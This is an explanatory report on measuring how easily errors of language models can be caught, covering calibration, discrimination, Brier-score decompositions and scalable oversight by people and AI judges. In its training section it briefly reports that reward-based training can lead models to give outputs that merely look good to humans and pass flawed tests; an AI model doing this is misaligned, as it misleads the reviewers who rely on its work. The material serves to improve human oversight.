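# Why more accurate AI models need not be easier to check

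## Accuracy, confidence and checking are different things

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make mistakes when they answer questions, write code or summarise documents. Anyone who relies on their output has reason to care how common these errors are and how easily someone can spot them before they do harm. Developers constantly measure the error rate, but it doesn't show how easy the errors are to spot, which gets much less attention.

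Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions, and the older one gets 300 wrong and the newer one 50. A reviewer has time to check a random half of each assistant's answers. If we assume for now that she recognises every error she looks at, she will find about half of each assistant's errors, or roughly 150 from the older one and 25 from the newer one.

If she picks 500 answers at random, she will find about half the errors in both cases, roughly 150 from the older assistant and 25 from the newer. To do better, she needs some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose each assistant gives a confidence score with every answer, and she reads the 500 answers with the lowest scores. For the older assistant, those might include 270 of the 300 errors. For the newer one, they might include 48 of the 50 errors or only 30, and she can't work out which from its error rate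 alone.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in the pile | Right answers in the pile | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 300 | 270 | 230 | 90% | 33% |
| Newer assistant, helpful confidence | 50 | 48 | 452 | 96% | 48% |
| Newer assistant, unhelpful confidence | 50 | 30 | 470 | 60% | 49% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which in these invented counts is 70% for the older assistant and 95% for the newer. The error rate is the share that are wrong. A checker is the person or process that decides which answers to flag, here a rule that flags the 500 least confident. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. In the bottom row the two rates are close together, so flagging by confidence is barely better than flagging at random. Even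 so, that row leaves 20 errors unflagged, against 30 for the older assistant. Errors can be harder to find and still do less damage in total, because there are fewer of them.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

This report treats each answer as either right or wrong, which requires an agreed standard for judging it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists the usual standards: an exact match with a reference answer, code that passes its tests, and a verified final result in mathematics. Long free-form writing is harder to judge because many different answers may be acceptable and one answer may be partly right.

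Confidence is any number that somebody reads as the chance that the event holds. One way to get such a number from a language model is to multiply the probabilities it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. The result can be low merely because there are many ways to phrase the same fact. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided this problem for trivia questions by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and taking the probability of "true". A second way is to ask the model to state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). A third is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement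 is coarse (ten samples can only give steps of a tenth). Hedging and refusals also carry some information. A model may do well on one of these signals and badly on another, so a claim about "the model's confidence" needs to specify which signal it means.

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. The first is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the observed frequency of right answers. In the simplest case, given by Lane (2025) in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, ten answers each have a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, so the calibration is perfect. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer at 0.7 is off by 0.3 if right and by 0.7 if wrong, and no single answer can match its confidence exactly unless that confidence is 0 or 1. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error (ECE), is computed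 by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

The other quality, discrimination, is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

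A confidence signal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Similarly, if the older assistant above put 70% on everything and the newer put 95% on everything, both could be perfectly calibrated and the newer would be far more accurate, but the reviewer would again have to pick answers to check at random. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an example of the reverse, with 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. The confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, yet anyone who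 noticed the pattern could find every error.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that two models that are both right 90% of the time "are not interchangeable", because one may flag its errors while the other presents them just like its correct answers. They are right that this difference is important, but they attribute it to calibration, and a model that is right 90% of the time can meet their definition of calibration by putting 90% confidence on every answer, which flags no errors. Flagging errors requires discrimination, which means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also consider AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less useful in deployment than calibration, whereas Yona and colleagues want evaluators to put discrimination first. Which of them is right seems to depend on the decision. Someone choosing whether to act on one medical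 answer needs "80%" to mean an 80% chance of being correct, while a reviewer who has time to check 500 answers only needs the answers ranked by how likely they are to be wrong.

Developers rarely publish either quantity. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

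To turn confidence scores into decisions, the checker needs a threshold below which answers are flagged for review. A higher threshold catches more errors but also sends more right answers to review, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Papers report these rates differently. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) counts right answers as the "positives" and reports the shares of right and wrong answers that pass the threshold, so the detection rate is one minus the share of wrong answers that pass. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) addresses the reviewer's concern more directly by reporting the fraction of would-be errors that reach review and the fraction of wrong decisions that escape it.

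### Three senses of "easy to check"

So far, the only guide to errors we have considered is the assistant's own confidence. Someone who says a model's errors are easy to check might mean that the model signals them, that another model can find them, or that a person can find them. The same error can be easy to check in one of these senses but not in another.

Discrimination is how well a signal that the checker can see separates a model's wrong answers from its correct ones. If it separates them well, people can save their effort for the answers marked as unreliable, which is the use Servajean and Servajean have in mind.

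A second model can check an answer by reading it alongside the question and reaching its own verdict, so it may catch an error that the first model made with full confidence. It may also make the same error if both models learned the same false date from the same web pages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model, and that developers will hand much of it to cheaper AI judges. It concedes that these judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the model they oversee.

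People usually see the model's text but not its token probabilities. As a result, the model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers can differ in how well they track its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. In an example they made up to illustrate the method, the model assigns a probability of only 0.46 to its chosen answer, but its explanation doesn't convey this. A person who reads the explanation puts the probability at 0.95, and the answer is wrong.

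The second and third questions can have different answers, as a piece of code shows. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) prints a short function that is supposed to refuse access to any file outside a directory called "/safedir". The function only tests whether the file's path begins with those characters, so it would also allow access to files in a directory called "/safedir2". It looks sensible and would work on ordinary inputs, so a hurried reader could easily approve it. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques, pointed out the flaw.

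*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes mistakes people make because they lack time, attention or care, which it regards as tractable, from tasks people cannot judge well even with perfect information and plenty of time. In either case, we can't assume that the reviewer recognises every error she looks at. If 30 of the newer assistant's 50 errors reach her and she recognises 20 of them, the overall detection rate is 40%, rather than the 60% it would be if she recognised all 30.

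The thesis is that when a model's error rate falls, a given checker will not necessarily catch a larger share, or even the same share, of the remaining errors at the same false-alarm rate. This does not imply that greater accuracy always makes errors harder to detect, and for some models and checkers, accuracy and detection may well improve together.

Some have made stronger claims. OpenAI, explaining why it built CriticGPT, wrote that "ChatGPT becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle", and Yona and colleagues, arguing for urgency, expect outputs to become harder for users to verify as they become more sophisticated. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a measured trend. The weaker claim, that more accurate models need not be easier to check, is enough to make a falling error rate an unsafe guide to how much checking can accomplish.

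### How developers train the models

Training determines both what a model gets right and how reliable its confidence is. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model a vast body of text and adjust its internal weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens for the flagship model, taken from web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the result a base model, which has broad information but has not yet been refined for a particular use. Its token probabilities come directly from this training, but they are predictions about text, and what usually comes next in text is not always true.

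Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant, often starting with example answers for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, calls RLHF the most common form of preference-based training. Because the reward is based on people's preferences, it favours correct answers when people can recognise them and convincing answers when they can't. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* warns that models may "learn to give outputs that look good to humans".

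Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic test. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name, and in its version the model earns a reward only if a check verifies that its answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such checks: unit tests for code, proof checkers for formal logic, symbolic verification for mathematics, and database lookups for facts. These checks don't depend on human taste, but incorrect code can still pass because of a gap in its tests. A simple pass-or-fail reward also gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer that the model could derive.

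### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers call the reviewer's problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced it as the problem of training a system well when there is only enough time to evaluate its work carefully on occasion. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an office well enough to satisfy a user who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so developers rely on quick checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess.

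Later definitions of scalable oversight put more emphasis on limited ability than on limited time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. Limited time is still a problem, however. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human review long before experts become unable to understand it.

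Proposed methods mostly use AI to help the overseer. In debate, a model argues both for and against an answer and a person judges. In critique, a model points out possible flaws, as CriticGPT does. To test such methods on current systems, Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and the experts grade the outcome at the end. Experts are needed because calculating a detection rate requires a list of the errors actually present, which doesn't exist outside an experiment for work that no expert has graded.

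## How a score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Once experts have graded a model's answers, each answer has two numbers, the model's confidence s and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual way to judge the confidences is to give each answer a penalty and average the penalties. The most popular penalty is the squared gap (s − y)², which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer gets a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one gets 0.81. The average penalty is called the Brier score, and a lower score is better.

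A model can improve its Brier score through higher accuracy, better calibration or better discrimination. Only discrimination helps a reviewer decide which answers to read. The score combines all three, but short algebra separates them.

### Deriving the split

Take all the answers to which the model gave one particular confidence s, and let q be the share of them that are right. (A perfectly calibrated model has q = s at every level.) The right answers in this group cost (1 − s)² each and the wrong ones s², so the average penalty in the group is

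q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = s² − 2sq + q.

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

(s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The part q(1 − q) doesn't depend on s, so the penalty is lowest when s = q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. The plain gap |s − y| would not qualify, because a forecaster who thought an answer 70% likely to be right would expect the lowest average penalty from stating 100%.

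The next step is to average over all the groups, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers. With E for this average,

Brier score = E[(s − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

The average of q is simply the accuracy a, and the average of q² is a² + Var(q), where Var(q) is the variance of q across answers. So E[q(1 − q)] equals a − a² − Var(q), and

Brier score = E[(s − q)²] − Var(q) + a(1 − a).

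*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the same steps for human beliefs. The reliability term, E[(s − q)²], is the mean squared gap between confidence and the observed frequency of being right. It is zero for a calibrated model. Because lower values are better, Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010) remark in *Why hydrological forecasts should be evaluated using information theory* that "unreliability" would be a more accurate name.

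Var(q) is the resolution, which is how much the frequency of being right varies from one confidence level to another. The formula subtracts it, so more resolution means a better score. Resolution uses the confidence levels only as labels for groups of answers. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, tells forecasters that a system can have resolution even when its forecasts are wrong, if it separates one type of outcome from another. A model that put 20% on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one would have as much resolution as possible, and a reviewer who had noticed the pattern would read the high-confidence answers to find the errors.

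The uncertainty term, a(1 − a), is the score a model would get by giving its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer. It is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. Resolution cannot exceed this term, because a(1 − a) minus the resolution equals E[q(1 − q)], which cannot be negative. The resolution equals a(1 − a) only if the answers at each confidence level are all right or all wrong. A very accurate model can therefore have a tiny resolution merely because its uncertainty term is small.

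Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, published this split in 1973, after related work by Sanders in 1963. His derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation that also shows what the terms mean in practice. Replacing every confidence with the frequency q that goes with it improves the score by exactly the reliability term. These corrected confidences score better than a constant confidence of a, by an amount equal to the resolution.

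DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that any proper score for a yes-or-no event splits into a calibration part and a part they linked to "refinement". For the Brier score, the second part is E[q(1 − q)], where q is how often the event happens when a given forecast is made. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration is no evidence of expertise, since a forecaster can always make the calibration part arbitrarily small. They would test forecasters by the whole Brier score instead.

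That advice works for weather forecasters because they all forecast the same weather. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) scored four sets of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, and the uncertainty term was 0.244 for all four. The European weather centre's forecasts scored worst, at 0.266, which is worse than stating the average frequency of rain every day. They separated wet days from dry ones better than two of the other three sets did, but poor calibration added 0.066 to their score.

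With a language model, the event is that the model's own answer is right, so a more accurate model has a smaller uncertainty term regardless of its confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which applies the split to reasoning models, notes that uncertainty terms are comparable only for one model on one dataset. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) omits the term when it compares kinds of self-assessment. Whole Brier scores need the same caution, because when two models differ in accuracy, the gap between their scores may reflect little else.

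### Three calibrated models

Three invented models show how far the terms can move apart. All three are perfectly calibrated, so their reliability terms are zero.

Model A is right 70% of the time. It gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. Its uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Both confidence levels are 0.2 from the average of 0.7, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and the Brier score is 0.17.

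Model B is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Its uncertainty term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Its reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score is also 0.0475.

Model C is also right 95% of the time, but it gives half its answers a confidence of 1.0 and the other half 0.9. Both levels are 0.05 from the average, so the resolution is 0.0025 and the Brier score is 0.045.

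A reviewer reads the less confident half of each model's answers and, as before, recognises every error she reads. Of 100 answers from A, 30 are wrong, and 25 of those are in the half with a confidence of 0.5, so she finds 83% of the errors. B's confidence is the same for every answer, so she can't sort them and finds half the errors. All of C's errors are in the half with a confidence of 0.9, so she finds all of them.

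| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty term | Resolution | Brier score | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 83% | 36% | 5% |
| B | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| C | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 100% | 47% | 0% |

B's Brier score is less than a third of A's, although B's confidence is no help in identifying its errors. Going from A to B lowers the uncertainty term by 0.1625 and resolution by 0.04, but the score shows only the net improvement of 0.1225. If the reviewer accepted the same 36% false-alarm rate for B as for A, she would find only 36% of B's errors.

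For most purposes B is still the better model. After review, 2.5% of B's answers are wrong and unflagged, compared with 5% of A's. B does as well with no review as A does when somebody reads half of A's output. But improving B's results further takes a lot of reading, because the reviewer has to read another 10% of its answers to find each extra 10% of its errors.

B and C have the same accuracy, and their scores differ by only 0.0025. Few people would notice that gap in a table of results, but the reviewer finds half of one model's errors and all of the other's. Resolution is also a poor guide to the detection rate, at least between models of different accuracy. A has sixteen times the resolution of C but a lower detection rate, because C has much less uncertainty to resolve.

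Miscalibration, like high accuracy, can make the Brier score a misleading guide to how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean's model has 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. If it is right 95% of the time, its Brier score is 0.05 × 0.99² = 0.049, slightly worse than B's, yet its resolution is 0.0475, the maximum possible at that accuracy.

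Real confidence signals can differ in the same way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated in words, agreement among repeated answers and a signal from inside the network. The researchers had registered a prediction that ECE would rank the three, but it was between 0.036 and 0.043 for all of them, too close to tell them apart. Agreement among answers, however, had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The three signals covered partly different sets of questions, so the ECE comparison is imperfect, but it shows how little ECE may reveal about how useful a signal is to a reviewer.

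Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, found a similar result for image classifiers. On a standard set of photographs, two signals both had an ECE of about 1%, but one had a Brier score of 0.115 and the other 0.168. Assigning every photograph a confidence of 78.3%, the classifier's reported accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.170. The signal that scored 0.168 was therefore calibrated but contained almost no information about which photographs the classifier had got wrong.

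### Other proper scores

Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the split for every strictly proper score and for events with any finite number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, let L(p, q) be the average penalty when the forecaster states p and the true probability is q. A forecaster who states the true probability still receives an average penalty of L(q, q), which Bröcker calls the entropy and writes e(q). Stating p instead adds d(p, q) = L(p, q) − e(q), which is never negative for a proper score.

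Within the group of answers with confidence s, the average penalty is e(q) + d(s, q). Someone who ignored the groups and always stated a would pay e(q) + d(a, q) in each group, and e(a) on average over all of them. The average of e(q) is therefore e(a) − E[d(a, q)], which gives

average score = e(a) − E[d(a, q)] + E[d(s, q)].

From left to right, the terms are uncertainty, resolution and reliability. The decomposition gives the Brier split again when e(a) = a(1 − a) and d is the squared difference.

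The other widely used score is the log score, which gives a penalty of −log s for a right answer and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one. Logarithms to base 2 give the penalty in bits. A wrong answer given with 50% confidence has a penalty of one bit, and the penalty grows as confidence in the wrong answer rises. For this score, the uncertainty term is Shannon's entropy, −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a). The resolution is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is the average number of bits by which learning the confidence reduces a person's uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Weijs and colleagues call resolution "correct information" and the reliability term "wrong information", which calibration can remove.

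In bits, A has an uncertainty term of 0.881 and a resolution of 0.147, for a score of 0.734. B scores 0.286 with no resolution, and C scores 0.286 − 0.052 = 0.234. The three models rank in the same order as before, but A and C switch places when ranked by the share of uncertainty resolved. By the log score, C's confidence removes 18% of its uncertainty and A's removes 17%, compared with 5% for C and 19% for A by the Brier score. Weijs and colleagues describe the Brier terms as approximations to the log-score terms, and the approximation is evidently rough for very accurate models. A claim that one model "knows more about its errors" than another may therefore be true under one proper score and false under the other.

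If C got one answer wrong after giving it a confidence of 1.0, its log score would be infinite, even though the reviewer would still find nearly all its errors. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is 1. Oberman and colleagues adjusted their probabilities slightly to keep them away from 0 and 1.

### Information lost on the way to a single number

B's resolution of zero has two possible explanations. There may be nothing about its answers that distinguishes the errors, or there may be something that its confidence leaves out. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate these cases with a finer split. Let X be everything that a checker could observe about an answer, including the model's confidence, and let r be the chance that the answer is right given X. Then

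Brier score = E[(s − q)²] + E[(q − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)].

The middle term, E[(q − r)²], measures information loss, also called grouping loss. Answers with the same confidence may have quite different chances of being right, and this term is the average squared distance between those chances, r, and the overall frequency of right answers at that confidence, q. The term E[r(1 − r)] is the uncertainty that remains even after using all of X. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of a forecaster who states 0.5 for two equally common kinds of case whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, of which 0.16 is information loss.

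Suppose B answers two kinds of question equally often, and is always right on one kind and right 90% of the time on the other. B still gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Its score of 0.0475 consists of 0.0025 of information loss and 0.045 of remaining uncertainty. A reviewer who sorted the answers by kind of question would do exactly as well as she did with C. She could not learn from any calibration test on B's confidence that this was possible, because B is perfectly calibrated whether or not the two kinds exist.

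*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a plausible example with two groups of questions, one about the capitals of US states and the other about citations to theorems in functional analysis. A model's confidence could be too low on the capitals and too high on the citations, yet perfectly calibrated over the two groups together. The paper proposes requiring calibration within many such groups. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) describes itself as the first work to study grouping loss in generative language models.

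The usual way to fix poor confidence estimates is recalibration. If graded answers show that a model's "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time, for example, recalibration changes the 90% to 70%. This can remove the reliability term but cannot recover lost information, because the new number depends only on the old one. Bröcker showed that a forecast computed from another forecast never has more resolution than the original. If recalibration keeps the confidences in the same order without merging any of them, a reviewer who chooses answers by rank will read the same ones as before.

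If the correction merges distinct confidences, it can lose more information. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method that other researchers had recommended for its low calibration error. The method sorts confidences into fixed bins and replaces each confidence with the frequency observed in its bin. On a set of small images in ten categories, averaged over seven classifiers, it cut the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.0006 to 0.0001. But the full score worsened from 0.008 to 0.018, and the classifiers' error rate rose from 5% to 11%. A smoother correction improved calibration with almost none of this loss.

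Some of the information missing from stated confidence is available inside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared the confidence that reasoning models stated with that of a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the answer is right. In both model families it examined, the stated confidence was too high, while the probe had a reliability term of almost zero and higher resolution, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones better. A developer who can run such a probe would have a better guide to the errors than a user who sees only the stated number. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) considers developers who have richer information while fitting a correction but must release a single number based on the original confidence. That number still can't distinguish between answers that had the same original confidence.

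The size of the remaining term, E[r(1 − r)], depends on what X includes. Some uncertainty about tomorrow's rain would remain whichever existing instruments we used. But when a question has a definite answer, the question and the model's answer together determine whether the model is right. If X includes both, r is always 0 or 1 and no uncertainty remains. In that sense every error is detectable in principle, though this is little help in detecting errors in practice.

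For example, a model may state that a certain 200-digit number is prime. The digits determine whether that is true, but a person can't tell by reading them. A short program can test the number in well under a second. The useful limit is therefore what a particular checker can work out with the time, knowledge and tools it has. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the related point that the "irreducible" part of a score is relative to what someone can observe. They are concerned with missing observations, whereas the person with the 200-digit number has observed everything but can't do the calculation.

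Their formula still covers this case if we treat the checker's verdict as another observation. Let r be the chance that the answer is right given both the model's confidence and the verdict. Then E[(q − r)²] is the resolution that the verdict adds to the confidence. For the prime number, the program's verdict removes all the uncertainty that the confidence left, while a person's guess removes none. So the same answers can have a different limit for a second model, a program and a human reader, even though the model's own confidence is the same in all three cases.

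### Estimating the terms

The formulas require q, the true frequency of right answers at each confidence level. In a real test, many confidence levels occur only once, so researchers sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and use the frequency of right answers in each bin.

Wide bins hide differences among the answers they contain. They also make the terms add up to the score of the bin averages, which, as Siegert explains, generally differs from the score of the original confidences. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, this mismatch was between 0.003 and 0.006 for stated confidence. A mismatch of that size would hardly matter for model A, but for C it would be larger than the entire resolution of 0.0025, which is all that distinguishes C from B.

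Narrow bins have the opposite fault and overstate resolution. Suppose B's confidences all differ slightly and meaninglessly around 0.95, and a researcher gives every answer its own bin. The frequency in each bin is then 0 or 1, and B appears to have the highest possible resolution, though it has none. The effect is weaker with fewer bins but doesn't vanish. With 100 answers in ten bins of ten, B would show an average resolution of about 0.0043, more than C really has. With 1,000 answers in ten equal bins, the figure falls to about 0.0004. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns more generally that sample frequencies make the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration look better than it is.

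The choice of bin width is also arbitrary. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 86 rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) regrouped 123 rain forecasts from 1920 and found that two bins lost too much information, while narrow bins can hold too few forecasts to measure a frequency.

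Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that chooses the bins from the data. It assumes only that answers with higher confidence are right at least as often as answers with lower confidence. CORP sorts the answers by confidence and starts with each answer as its own group. Wherever a group has a higher frequency of right answers than the next group up, it merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall as confidence rises. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.

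Take five answers with confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, of which the second, fourth and fifth are right. The second answer is right and the third is wrong, which breaks the rule, so they merge into a group with a frequency of 0.5. The corrected confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The original Brier score is 0.19, the corrected confidences score 0.10, and a constant confidence of 0.6 scores 0.24. By Siegert's differences, the reliability term is 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09, the resolution is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, and the uncertainty term is 0.24. The terms add up exactly, none of them can be negative, and the method doesn't require choosing a number of bins.

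Five answers are far too few to establish that a model has resolution. Small samples tend to overstate resolution, and CORP reduces this bias without removing it. If B's confidence varied in a way unrelated to whether its answers were right, CORP would still show an average resolution of about 0.002 on 100 answers, roughly half the figure from ten bins. CORP would also miss a signal that runs backwards, such as that of the model that put 20% on its right answers and 80% on its wrong ones. To limit the bias, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend learning the corrected confidences from one set of graded answers and computing the terms on another. That requires more graded answers, and most of an accurate model's answers will be right. Even 1,000 answers from B or C would contain only about 50 errors.

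## How to measure error detection when errors are rare

When a model is very accurate, researchers have few errors to study. Measures of error detection that roughly agree when errors are common also disagree when errors are rare, so the same checker can look excellent by one measure and nearly useless by another.

Suppose a checker flags 80% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, the checker flags 160 wrong answers and 80 right ones. Its flag precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 160/240, or 67%. If the model gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong, the checker flags 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so its precision falls to 7.5%. A reviewer who reads every flagged answer now reads 13.4 answers for each error she finds, up from 1.5.

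With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and e for the error rate,

flag precision = de / (de + f(1 − e)).

As e shrinks, de goes to zero while f(1 − e) settles close to f, so right answers come to dominate the pile.

| Error rate of the model | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the flag | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Flag precision | 67% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Answers read per error found | 1.5 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
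| Answers read per 1,000 | 240 | 135 | 107 |
| Resolution as a share of uncertainty, Brier score | 43% | 20% | 5% |
| Resolution as a share of uncertainty, log score | 38% | 31% | 24% |
| Undetected errors per 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 2 |

The checker is no weaker in the last column than in the first. AUROC stays the same because it compares one random right answer with one random wrong answer, however many there are of each. (For a yes-or-no flag, counting ties as half, it equals (1 + d − f)/2.)

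As errors become rarer, resolution falls steeply as a share of uncertainty under the Brier score, but most of that drop comes from the choice of score. At a 1% error rate, a flagged answer is still 92.5% likely to be right and an unflagged one 99.8%. Both figures are close to the average of 99%, and the Brier score squares these small gaps, which shrinks them further. The log score responds more to ratios, and a flagged answer is still more than seven times as likely to be wrong as the average answer, so under the log score the share falls only from 38% to 24%.

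The number of answers the reviewer reads falls from 240 to 107, but it can't go much lower. Even if the model made no errors, the reviewer would still read 100 correct answers in every 1,000.

Scientific conferences already face this problem when they screen papers for references that a language model made up. The detection company GPTZero found such references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automatic reference checkers on a collection in which 54% of the entries were bad. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of the bad references and 15% of the good ones, so about 87% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of references were bad and these two rates stayed the same, 11% of its flags would be correct.

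Gemini 2.5 Pro would have higher precision, at 16%, because it flagged only 5% of good references, but it flagged only 48% of the bad ones. In 1,000 references with 20 bad ones, it would flag about 59 and find 10, while Opus would flag about 169 and find 18. Kim and colleagues argue that the false-alarm rate decides whether a conference can use a checker, since a person has to review every flag. That seems right for an organiser with thousands of papers and few volunteers, but a journal editor with one paper might gladly look up a few extra references to catch nearly all the bad ones. Both calculations assume that the rates hold for real submissions, whereas the collection contains many artificial errors, in roughly equal numbers of each type.

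### Measuring across thresholds

The detection rate depends on the threshold for flagging, so researchers often use a risk-coverage curve to show all the thresholds at once. They sort the answers by confidence, accept the most confident share (the coverage), and plot the error rate among the accepted answers as that share grows. Accepting some answers and withholding the rest is called selective prediction.

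*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) draws such curves for 20 models on 524 questions. After answering, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the 10% it was most confident about, because it withdrew most of its right answers and kept many of its wrong ones.

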